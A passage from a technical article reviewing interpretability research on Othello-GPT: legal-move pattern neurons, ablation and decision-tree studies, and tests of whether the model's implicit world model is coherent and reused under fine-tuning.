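| Rest of the edge | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Second ring | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Third ring | 12 | 17 | 204 |
| Centre | 4 | 19 | 76 |
| Whole board | 64 | | 1,036 |

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* gives the same total, although only the 960 patterns for the playable squares ever matter.

Because this finite list is the exact rule, a neuron that detects one of the patterns may implement part of the rule without approximation, unlike the neuron that marks the column below A4 as "yours", which is sometimes wrong.

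A single neuron can detect a pattern exactly. For example, C0 is a legal move if C0 is empty, D1 is "yours" and E2 is "mine", because playing there outflanks the single disc on D1 along the diagonal. (The neuron studies number the columns from 0 to 7.) If the residual stream contains a 1 for each of these three conditions that is true and a 0 for each that is false, the neuron can add the three numbers and subtract 2. The result is positive only when all three conditions are true.

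Detecting patterns in two different directions is harder. Suppose C0 is empty and a neuron should fire if D1 is "yours" and E2 is "mine", or if C1 is "yours" and C2 is "mine". With weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ for these four conditions and a threshold $\theta$, it needs

$$w_1 + w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_3 + w_4 > \theta$$

It must also stay silent when only the two "yours" conditions hold, or only the two "mine" conditions:

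$$w_1 + w_3 \leq \theta, \qquad w_2 + w_4 \leq \theta$$

Adding each pair of conditions shows that the sum of all four weights would have to be both more than $2\theta$ and at most $2\theta$, so a neuron that reads only the separate squares can't meet all the conditions. The network can instead use different neurons for different directions, each raising the score of the same move.

### Neurons that match the patterns

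Nanda found a neuron of this kind, L5N1393, early in the work for *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. It seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd moves, and the reverse on even moves. This led Nanda to try the labels "mine" and "yours". Comparing the neuron's input weights with the probe's directions then showed the C0 pattern from the example above.

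Nearly all of the neuron's strong activations came from boards with the pattern, but its activation was negative on many other boards with the same pattern. The neuron also slightly raised the score of D1, even though D1 is occupied in the pattern and so can't be a legal move. Nanda suspected that the neuron's true condition included some further detail.

Lin and colleagues searched for such neurons systematically. They counted a neuron as on when its activation passed a threshold, and compared this with the patterns present on 60,000 boards. A neuron qualified if they could find a group of patterns, all making the same move legal, such that the neuron was on for nearly every board with at least one of those patterns and rarely on otherwise. Requiring the patterns to make the same move legal excludes neurons that are always on. These would otherwise score perfectly as detectors of "any pattern",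 since a player who moves always has a legal move and so at least one pattern is always present.

They found 610 neurons with an F1 score above 0.99, or about ten for each playable square. At this threshold, neurons in layers 4 to 6 alone matched 75.2% of all patterns. Including all neurons with an F1 score above 0.9 raised the figure to 90.6%. If these percentages are out of 1,036 patterns, that total includes 76 that can never occur, and the neurons match about 81% and 98% of the rest.

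This is good evidence that the network contains most of the exact rule in readable form, but weaker evidence that the neurons apply the rule without error. An F1 score of 0.99 allows some mistakes, and a score for a whole group of patterns gives little weight to the rare ones, which probably include most of the long lines.

Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on the residual stream after layer 5 can separate legal moves from illegal ones. The probes can also distinguish why a move is illegal: the square is occupied, the move outflanks nothing, or it would be legal only for the other player. Cao and colleagues leave to future work whether pushing the activations in these directions would change the model's predictions.

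### Switching off one neuron at a time

To test whether the network uses its pattern neurons, Lin and colleagues switched off each one in games where its patterns occurred. In layers 3 to 6, the probability of the move that the patterns make legal fell by an average of only 1.5%, while the probabilities of other squares barely changed (0.03%).

In layer 7, switching off a pattern neuron had the opposite effect, raising the probability of its move by an average of 15%, so these neurons lower the probability of legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on random games, in which every legal move is equally likely. Some correction would be useful because the neurons' contributions add up in the residual stream. A move that outflanks discs along two lines activates two groups of pattern neurons and is boosted twice, but it should end up only as likely as a move that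 outflanks along one.

A final layer that evens out the scores would also hide the importance of earlier neurons. If one of them stops raising a move's score, layer 7 may lower that score less. Nanda saw something like this in one case, where the last MLP lowered a move's score by less after he changed an earlier part of the network. Li and colleagues probably added to the problem by training Othello-GPT with dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's signals to zero during training. Because any one component's signal may be missing, the network tends to develop backups.

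Maar found a more extreme example of redundancy. The MLP in layer 7 normally receives everything that earlier layers have added to the stream, but Maar gave it only the stream as it was after layer 0, plus the output of layer 7's attention heads. The top prediction was still illegal only 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% for the intact network, although the F1 score for the full set of legal moves fell from 0.993 to 0.961. The pattern neurons in layers 5 and 6 can raise a move's score directly, but the network evidently doesn't need this direct contribution to choose a legal move. What these neurons compute may still reach the MLP through layer 7's attention heads, which can read the current token position as well as earlier ones.

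### Rough guesses and clock neurons

The network has some idea of the legal moves long before the pattern neurons run. Nanda and colleagues applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as if the network ended there, and checked how often the top prediction was illegal:

| After layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal (%) | 21.5 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

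The same procedure gave 85.6% on a network with random weights. The final figure of 0.1% is higher than the 0.01% that Li and colleagues reported, but the games and rounding differ. Each of the first few layers removes between a quarter and two fifths of the remaining errors. Layers 5, 6 and 7 each remove about 70% or more, which is consistent with the precise checks happening there.

Some early guesses seem to come from approximate rules. Lin and colleagues noticed that illegal empty squares next to a disc tend to get higher scores than other illegal squares. Every legal move is next to a disc, so favoring squares next to a disc is a sensible way to narrow the options, but many such squares are illegal.

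They also found "clock neurons", such as neuron 18 in layer 0, which respond to the number of moves played so far and hardly at all to which moves they were. These neurons could help because some squares become playable only at certain stages. No one can play in a corner in the first five moves, since the game starts in the centre and new discs must touch existing ones. In a random game, corners and edges are much more likely to be legal late on. If the network uses the clock neurons this way, they are heuristics in the strict sense. A rule based on the move number can be right on average but wrong for a particular board, because it doesn't take into account which discs are on the line.

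However, Lin and colleagues have not established how the network uses these neurons, which may have a more mundane purpose. Nanda points out that a head that spreads its attention evenly over all previous moves would give each one less weight as the game goes on, and a later component might have to correct for this. A neuron that tracks the move number could help correct it without favouring any square.

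### Describing neurons with decision trees

The decision trees that Singh, Wen and colleagues used in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* can find rules that matching neurons against a fixed list of patterns would miss. Each tree tests up to four yes-or-no facts in a row, chosen from 320: three for each square of the board, 64 for which square the latest move filled and 64 for which discs it flipped. Each test depends on the earlier answers, and following the branches that lead to high activations gives a readable rule, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is yours and E2 is mine".

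The researchers trained the trees on 6,000 games and scored them by $R^2$, the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that its tree explains. In layer 5, the trees for 913 of the 2,048 neurons scored above 0.7. A weighted sum of a few of the same facts did worse, as expected if the neurons respond to combinations of conditions.

The count of 913 could be too high, because an $R^2$ of 0.7 can leave almost a third of the variation unexplained, and a neuron that counts as rule-based may also be doing something else. It could also be too low, because each tree is limited to four questions. An exact pattern with $k$ outflanked discs has $k+2$ conditions, so a tree can check it in full only if $k$ is one or two, which is true of 532 of the 960 patterns. A neuron that perfectly detected a longer line might therefore get a low score. Singh and colleagues mention conditions with five parts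 as a limitation of their method.

Next, they replaced the activations of the well-described neurons in whole layers with the trees' predictions while the network ran. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed these neurons or fixed them at their average activations, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute to the network's move predictions, which a good statistical fit alone would not guarantee.

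But the test replaced only some of a layer's neurons with rules. Those with poor descriptions stayed in place, and in layer 5 they were the majority. The trees also received the true board instead of the one the network had computed. This probably made little difference, since trees trained on the probe's readings of the board described the neurons about as well.

### Switching off all the neurons for one pattern

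With the trees, researchers can also switch off every known detector of a pattern at once, which removes some of the backups that weaken single-neuron tests. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues picked two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly chose one as the target and the other as the control, then switched off all the neurons whose trees matched the target. If these neurons detect the target pattern, the move's probability should fall when that pattern is present, but much less when only the control pattern is present.

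The results were clearer for the 48 squares outside the middle 4×4 block than for the board as a whole:

| Effect on the move's probability | Outer 48: target | Outer 48: control | All 60: target | All 60: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% | 19.1% | 6.2% |
| Below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Average fall, in percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 3.1 |

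The control involves the same move with the same neurons missing, so a general loss of performance should affect both cases about equally. On the outer squares, the probability fell below 1% of its original value ten times as often with the target pattern as with the control. The average fall was only twice as large, though, so how specific the neurons look depends heavily on the measure. Singh and colleagues think the detectors for squares near the centre share more of their behaviour, which would explain the weaker results there.

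Accuracy barely changed in any of these tests. On the outer squares it was still 99.8% with the target pattern, compared with nearly 100% before. This is partly because a prediction counts as accurate as long as every legal move scores higher than every illegal one. Illegal squares score so low that a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above them. In one example, the score of D1 fell from 8.56 to 2.60, which cuts its odds against the other legal moves by a factor of nearly 400 if their scores stay the same. The prediction still counted as accurate because the illegal squares scored about 2.26.

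Even by the more sensitive measures, the effect was far from complete. In about two thirds of the target cases on the outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms that predict legal moves. The missing ones could include detectors that their trees don't describe well, or the compensation in layer 7.

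The choice of positions may also explain some of the remaining probability. The researchers selected positions that had the target pattern and lacked the control pattern, but each playable square has at least 15 patterns, so a third could also have made the move legal. In that case, the network should still predict the move. Restricting the test to positions where the target is the only pattern that makes the move legal would show how much of the remaining probability is due to other patterns.

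A second copy of the board is a less likely reason. Singh and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the residual stream after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, compared with 99.4% before the removal. They take 33% to be chance, but always answering "empty" should score higher, so either the score gives equal weight to the three labels or the new probe trained badly. If the result holds, any backups at this stage are in how the network uses the board rather than in a second linear encoding of it.

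### Late in the game, the moves can come before the board

If the network always computed the board and then checked it for patterns, it should finish the board before it finds the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by comparing, for each position, the earliest layer at which the probe classified all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the unembedding ranked every legal move above every illegal one.

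In the first half of the game, the board usually came before the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with looser requirements, since the earlier result could mean that the network doesn't need a full board. In one version, the probe had to get only 90% of the squares right. In another, it had to get only the squares that make each legal move playable, which is very lenient because ruling out the illegal moves requires other squares too. The legal moves still often came first.

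Part of the pattern may arise because ranking the moves gets easier as the board fills up. With three empty squares and two legal moves, a network with information only about which squares were empty would rank the two legal moves first one time in three by chance. This can't explain much around move 30, when about half the board is still empty, but it could explain some of the increase near the end.

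Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has simpler ways to find legal moves in the endgame, when most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be legal. It might, for instance, combine whether a square is empty with whether discs of one owner surround it or whether it is on the edge. Yet their edits to the encoded board still worked almost perfectly after move 30. The network may therefore run several methods in parallel, or make a rough prediction in the early layers and later use the board to correct it.

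The encoded board also becomes less accurate near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network stops computing the full board because it has other methods, or uses other methods because the board has become too hard to compute. The growing probability of illegal moves late in the game favours the second explanation, since simpler methods good enough to replace the board should have kept that probability low.

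### Whether single neurons are the right unit

The work on pattern neurons and trees assumes that it makes sense to interpret neurons individually. Many researchers have doubted this because of superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons spreads each feature over many neurons, and each neuron responds to several unrelated features. In one image model, for example, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

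Several recent studies of language models support using individual neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples.

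Othello-GPT is a favourable case for finding single neurons that detect specific patterns. Each layer has 2,048 neurons, more than twice the number of patterns that matter, so there is little need for one neuron to handle several patterns. A more basic reason to expect single neurons to detect patterns is that checking whether several conditions hold at once requires a non-linear step, and an MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately.

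Singh and colleagues acknowledge that trees fitted to one neuron at a time can miss computations visible only across a group. Maar's failure to reproduce the flips from single-neuron rules may be an example. Singh and colleagues' replacement test partly addresses this concern for the well-described neurons, because replacing many of them together should have caused much more damage if they depended on each other in ways the separate trees had missed.

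Readable neurons also don't guarantee a short explanation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents neurons as sparse, predictable units that researchers can describe concisely. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if researchers understood every one of those neurons, the full explanation could still be very long. For legal moves in Othello, the rules give all 960 patterns in advance, so researchers can at least measure how many they have found.

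## Does the model treat the same position alike, however it was reached?

If Othello-GPT computes the board state by adding up many local rules, those rules might give different results for the same position depending on how the game reached it. The neuron that marks the column below A4 as "yours" fires only when A4 is the latest move. If a game reaches the same board with a different last move, the network has to identify those discs correctly using other rules. If those rules give a different answer, the network would predict different moves for identical boards, which researchers can check using only its predictions.

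### Why a high rate of legal moves proves little

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified version of Connect-4 to show the problem with counting legal moves. Two players take turns dropping discs into 7 columns that hold 1,000 discs each. They play until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so a move is illegal only if its column is full.

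Now take a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7. It ignores the board completely. But a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and only one of these 1,001 heights rules out a move. The share of boards on which all seven moves are legal is therefore

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

and the model is right more than 99% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the rules completely if it accepts exactly the legal moves after every possible history. The Connect-4 model shows that coming very close to this standard guarantees almost nothing. Two different boards often allow the same next moves. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about machines with a finite number of states, implies that some continuation is legal from one board and illegal from the other, but it may be long. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, the shortest such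 continuation has four moves, and about 10<sup>28</sup> continuations of 29 moves are legal from both.

### Compression and distinction

The same thing happens at the start of an Othello game. Black can open with C5 or D6, and White has the same three replies to both:

| Two histories | Boards | Legal next moves |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | different | C4, C6, E6 |
| D6 | | C4, C6, E6 |
| C5, C6 | different | C7, D6, E3, F4 |
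| D6, C6 | | B6, C5, E3, F4 |
| C5, C6, D6 | same | C4, E6 |
| D6, C6, C5 | | C4, E6 |

A model that confused the two openings would still predict legal replies for White. Its mistake would appear only a move later, because "C6, C7" is a legal continuation after C5 but not after D6. After three moves the two games reach the same board, and from then on a model should treat them alike.

Vafa and colleagues turn these two requirements into measures. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold $\varepsilon$, which they set at 1%. Let $L_m(s)$ be the set of continuations the model accepts after the history $s$, and $L(q)$ the set the rules allow from the board $q$. For two histories, $D_m(s_1, s_2)$ contains the continuations the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, each cut off at the first move it rejects after $s_2$. $D(q_1, q_2)$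 is the corresponding set for two boards under the rules.

Compression compares two histories that lead to the same board. The same moves are legal after both, so a pair scores 1 if $D_m(s_1, s_2)$ is empty and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives E6 a probability of 40% after "C5, C6, D6" but only 0.5% after "D6, C6, C5", and ranks C4 first both times. Its top choice is legal in both cases, but it accepts E6 after only the first history, so the pair scores 0.

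Distinction compares histories that lead to different boards, and has two parts:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|D(q_1,q_2) \cap (L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|D(q_1,q_2)|}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|D_m(s_1,s_2) \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|D_m(s_1,s_2)|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences between the boards that the model reproduces, for example by accepting "C6, C7" after C5 and rejecting it after D6. Precision is the share of the differences the model produces that are real.

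An Othello game has too many possible continuations to list, so Vafa and colleagues sample them. To test compression, they simulate 1,000 random games and pick a board that at least two of them reach. They sample 30 continuations from the model after the first history, each running to the end of the game, and check whether every move also passes the threshold after the second. One failure among the roughly 1,500 moves gives the pair a score of 0, so the test is strict about how often the model can err. But it can miss large differences in probability, since a move could drop from 20% after one history to 2% after the other and still pass.

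### The two versions of Othello-GPT

The synthetic model passes almost perfectly and the championship model fails:

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship model | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan did worse than the synthetic model at compression, even when they had learned from random routes (0.50).

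A second experiment tested whether the models could cope with unexpected moves. Vafa and colleagues let each model play out games, but replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. They chose the replacements either at random or by taking the legal move that the model ranked lowest. The table shows the percentage of games in which the model made no illegal move:

| Model | Replacement | 0% replaced | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
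|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | random | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Synthetic | lowest-ranked | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 97 |
| Championship | random | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Championship | lowest-ranked | 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When each move has a 1% chance of being replaced, only about 45% of games contain a replacement. In the random version, 34% of the championship model's games failed, so about three in four of the games with a replacement failed, usually after just one replacement.

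Its perfect record without replacements is odd for a model whose top choice is illegal 5% of the time in human games. This is probably because the model stays on familiar lines when it chooses all the moves itself. If it always played its top choice, as the taxi models did in the equivalent test, it would also play the same game every time from a given start, and the 100% could come from very few different games.

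### Whether the older measures missed the gap

Li and colleagues' figures show a large difference between the two models, although Vafa and colleagues, writing two years later, say that existing measures show them performing similarly. The championship model's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, about 500 times as often as the synthetic model's. At these rates, if errors were independent, about 4% of the championship model's games would be legal throughout, compared with 99% of the synthetic model's. These estimates are close to the results with 10% of moves replaced. The lowest error rate of the two-layer probes was also more than five times as high for the championship model as for the synthetic model.

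One older measure did miss the gap: the linear probes for black and white, which could hardly read the colours in either model.

The new tests are still useful because they detect a kind of failure that an error rate does not. A model could predict illegal moves in 5% of positions and still make the same predictions for each position however it was reached. The championship model's compression score suggests that its predictions depend on the earlier moves as well as the current position.

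### A threshold that penalises good play

The championship model had a different task, though, which was to predict experts' choices. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that, in chess, next-move training gives such a model no reason to distinguish a terrible legal move from an illegal one. They also call the probability threshold "ad hoc" and avoid it in their tests by checking only whether the model's chosen move is legal.

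With a threshold of 1%, the model "rejects" any move that experts almost never play, which lowers both distinction scores. For example, C7 might be such a bad move after "C5, C6" that the model gives it a probability of 0.2%. The model then rejects "C6, C7" after both openings and loses recall, even if it represents the two boards perfectly. If a legal move is good on one board and bad on another, the model may accept it only on the first, which counts as a false difference and lowers precision.

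Compression should be affected less, because a move that is bad in a given position is bad however the game got there. But the history may still help a model predict human play, since the order of the opening moves can hold clues about the players' habits or skill. Small changes in probability are enough to push some moves across the 1% threshold. If this happened to just one in 300 of the sampled moves, fewer than 1% of pairs would pass. A score of 0.00 therefore doesn't show that the model treats identical boards very differently.

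Vafa and colleagues varied the threshold only for the taxi models. Lowering it from 1% to 0.0001% raised the compression score of a model trained on shortest routes from 0.10 to 0.70. They consider their conclusion stable because no taxi model did well on all three measures at any threshold. The conclusion may also hold for the championship model, but its compression score of 0.00 could change a lot with a different threshold.

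The replacement experiment is better evidence against the championship model, since a game fails only if the model makes an illegal move. It shows that whatever the model learned about the rules does not carry over to positions that experts rarely reach. The same experiment is much easier for the synthetic model, because random replacements resemble the random legal moves it was trained on.

### Why random games might teach the rules better

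In random games, the best possible prediction depends only on which moves are legal, so once the network knows the board and whose turn it is, the rest of the history doesn't help. In expert games, the network can also reduce its errors by learning openings, strategy and players' habits, and it rarely sees what happens after a bad move.

Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*. When agents always act the same way in a given state, a model cannot separate the effects of their actions from the intentions behind them. Random actions break the link between intention and action. In their coordination tasks, learned models became more accurate about the environment as the share of random actions in the training data increased. Unlike Othello-GPT, however, their models observe at least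 part of the state directly.

The two models were also trained on different amounts of data, which is a simpler explanation. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) proposes that the championship model did poorly because its dataset was small. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity found that more training games made models harder to trick into illegal moves, whether the games were random or not.

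Yuan and Søgaard trained GPT-2 on different numbers of Othello games, without earlier training on language. The table gives the percentage of top choices that were illegal:

| Training games | Human games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8 | 49.2 |
| 20,000 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| about 120,000 | 5.6 | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6 |
| 2 million | – | 10.4 |
| about 20 million | – | below 0.1 |

With 20,000 games each, the model trained on human games made fewer errors than the one trained on random games. Training on 120,000 human games also gave better results than training on 2 million random ones. But Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on its own kind of game, so these results don't show that human games teach the rules better. An expert's next move is easier to guess, and a correct guess is always a legal move. The figures suggest that randomness in the training games is not enough by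 itself, and that the synthetic model owes much of its accuracy to having 20 million games. To separate the effect of randomness from that of the number of games, researchers would have to train on equal numbers of random and human games and test both models on the same positions.

### Illegal moves in the synthetic model's own games

The synthetic model still breaks the rules occasionally. Cao and colleagues had it play 1,000 complete games, sampling each move according to the model's probabilities, and 115 of them contained an illegal move. They also plot the risk of an illegal move over the course of the game, which reaches 7.1% at move 58. Their main text describes this as the probability for the next move, but their appendix defines it as a running total:

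$$1 - \prod_{t' \leq t} \big(1 - p(t')\big)$$

Here $p(t')$ is the total probability the model gives to illegal moves at move $t'$. The 7.1% is therefore the chance of at least one illegal move by move 58, and the chance that move 58 itself is illegal is much lower. Spread evenly over the game, the risk would be about 0.13% per move. The 7.1% is lower than the 11.5% of games that actually contained an illegal move, at least partly because the average leaves out each game after its first illegal move, and these games tend to be riskier.

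A running total rises even if the risk per move stays constant, so the rise does not show that the model gets worse towards the end of the game, or that it switches to simpler methods there because the board has become too hard to compute.

The 7.1% also fits with the finding that only 0.01% of the model's top choices are illegal. If every position had ten legal moves with a probability of 9.99% each, and the remaining 0.1% were spread over illegal squares, the top choice would always be legal. But sampling from those probabilities would produce an illegal move about once in 1,000 turns, which gives a 5.6% chance of at least one over 58 moves. The compression test also ignores these small probabilities because its threshold is 1%, so a model can score 0.98 and still make an illegal move in one out of nine sampled games.

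### Detecting an illegal move from the activations

Cao and colleagues also tested what happens inside the network when it receives an illegal move. They took positions from 800 games and replaced the latest move with one that broke a rule. Their linear probe for legality was right 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The probe that also had to distinguish the three kinds of violation was right 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, although occupancy is the easiest part of the board to compute. This may be because the square is full after the move whether or not it was occupied before, so the network would have to retain what was there earlier.

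The training data contained no illegal moves, so the network did not need to learn a signal for them. The probes may instead detect a side effect of how it updates the board. A legal move always flips at least one disc, and the network encodes which discs the latest move flipped. If a move outflanks nothing, the signal for flipped discs should be weak or absent.

The same effect could explain their second detector, which requires no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations $z_t$ travel from one move to the next:

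$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

Cao and colleagues compare the length of each step with the usual length at that point in legal games. They then compare the average result for the four steps starting at the suspect move with the average for the four before it. They treat unusually short steps as a sign of an illegal move, as one would expect if such a move flips fewer discs.

The detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen illegal move higher than a randomly chosen legal one, was about 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It did best on moves that outflank nothing (0.76) and worst on moves to occupied squares (0.60). Measuring the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 for the best of eight types.

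This is too weak to monitor real games. At the cut-off Cao and colleagues chose, the original detector caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones. Only about one in 500 of the model's sampled moves is illegal, so about one in 240 alarms would be a real violation.

### What coherence means for a network of local rules

The synthetic model's scores are consistent with it using local rules. A network that had the correct board and checked it against the 960 line patterns would pass all of these tests, and so would a network with one general routine for scanning lines. Compression and distinction depend only on which moves a model accepts after each history, so they cannot separate two programs that accept the same moves.

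The scores do limit how badly the rules can fit together. The neuron for A4 was wrong about one time in six. If errors like that often reached the output, two move orders that reach the same board would often produce different predictions, because they trigger different rules. This happened in only about 2% of pairs, even though each comparison followed 30 continuations to the end of the game. Some of the rules may be rough, but the network as a whole cancels nearly all of the inconsistencies between them, as it did in the seven games where that neuron misfired.

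However, the compression test probably uses mostly easy cases. Among 1,000 random games, two rarely share a board after about the first ten moves, so nearly all the pairs differ only in their openings. A harder version would take late-game positions and reorder the last few moves without changing the resulting board. This would be harder because the encoded board is least accurate late in the game, and the latest moves determine which of the early neurons fire.

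## Does the model reuse the board when trained on a new task?

A person who can follow an Othello game can use the position to count the discs or see who holds the edges, as well as to find legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test whether trained networks can also use the position for different tasks. They give a network a new task with only a few examples and look at how it generalises.

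A few examples don't determine the answers for all other inputs, so any learner must have an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some ways of generalising over others. If a network is biased towards generalising by board position, what it learns about one list of moves should carry over to every other list that leads to the same position.

### Random answers for each board

The researchers fine-tune a network that has already learned to predict moves, which means they train it further on a small new dataset. Each dataset pairs 100 move lists with an answer of 0 or 1. The answers are random, except that lists leading to the same board always get the same one. They do this for 100 datasets, starting from the same network each time, and compare the answers of the 100 fine-tuned networks on a common set of move lists.

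No answer for a new board is right or wrong, so the test measures consistency instead of accuracy. Write $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for the answer to move list $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ for the board that $x$ leads to. The two scores start from these probabilities:

$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

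Ideally, the answers for two lists that lead to the same board always match, and those for different boards match half the time, as two coin tosses would. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They don't give a formula, but the simplest one that fits doubles both scores and subtracts 1 from the first.

Take four move lists that lead to two boards. Each string of digits below gives a network's answers after fine-tuning on four different datasets:

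| Moves | Board | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5, C6, D6 | A | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 |
| D6, C6, C5 | A | 0011 | 0110 | 0011 |
| E3, F3, F4 | B | 0101 | 0101 | 0011 |
| F4, F3, E3 | B | 0101 | 0000 | 0011 |
| **Respecting state** | | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Distinguishing state** | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Network 1 generalises by board. Network 2 treats every move list as a separate case, so its answers for the same board match only half the time. Network 3 gives both boards the same answer every time. A network can easily maximise either score alone, so it has to do well on both.

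These scores resemble the compression and distinction measures from the previous section, but they apply to what a network learns when trained on a new task rather than to its move predictions.

### The scores for Othello

Vafa and colleagues tested five architectures trained on 20 million games. Two are recurrent networks (a basic RNN and an LSTM), one is a transformer, and two are state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which also update a stored state at every move. For comparison, they fine-tuned networks of each type that started from random weights and had never been trained on Othello:

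| Network | Respecting: untrained | Respecting: pretrained | Distinguishing: untrained | Distinguishing: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Pretraining on move prediction left the transformer's score for respecting state unchanged and lowered its score for distinguishing state. If the simple rescaling is right, the pretrained transformer's answers matched 85% of the time when the boards were the same and 69% of the time when they differed. The untrained transformer's answers matched 85% and 58% of the time, so they depended more on the board. Pretraining made the other four architectures better at respecting state and worse at distinguishing it.

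MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that networks built a realistic model of the simplest systems, such as a walk along a line of up to five positions, but that this ability "faded fast" as the systems became more complex. The scores for distinguishing states fit this description, as all five networks scored lower on Othello than on the five-position line. But four of the five, including the transformer, were better at respecting state on Othello than on the line.

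The score for distinguishing state is also less informative than the other score. A network could rely entirely on the board and still score low, because it might give similar answers for similar boards, and boards from the same opening are often very similar. In their experiments on planetary orbits, Vafa and colleagues address this by calculating how a learner with direct access to the true state would generalise. They give no such benchmark for Othello, so it is unclear how far below 1 a good score would be.

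A network whose answers depended only on the board would score exactly 1 for respecting state, however similar the boards were. The fine-tuned transformer scored 0.703, so it must also be using something else about the moves, such as which one came last.

### Why an untrained transformer does so well

The choice of test games may partly explain why a transformer never trained on Othello respects the board as well as a trained one. In ordinary games, two move lists that lead to the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order. A network could therefore score well from the set of moves alone, without computing any flips. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves in different orders.

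But the position after each move also counted as a separate input, for a total of 2,100. Openings that contain the same moves after ten turns usually contain different moves after five. A network that only tracked which squares had been filled could still distinguish many of these positions, and would often give the same answer for identical boards.

An untrained transformer is close to being such a network. Attention adds up information from all earlier moves, and their order affects the result only through the position signals added to the input. A recurrent network processes the moves one by one, so their order affects its state even before training. This would explain why the untrained transformer scored 0.708 for respecting state and the untrained RNN only 0.228.

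The test also covers only the first ten moves of a single family of openings. Many of its inputs may be exact duplicates, since the 210 one-move lists can contain at most four different moves. Any network gives identical inputs the same answer, so if the scoring included pairs of duplicates, it would overstate how consistently all the networks give the same answer for the same board.

Changing the amount of fine-tuning data gives clearer evidence about the pretrained transformer:

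| Fine-tuning examples | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.363 |
| 50 | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| 500 | 0.578 | 0.853 |

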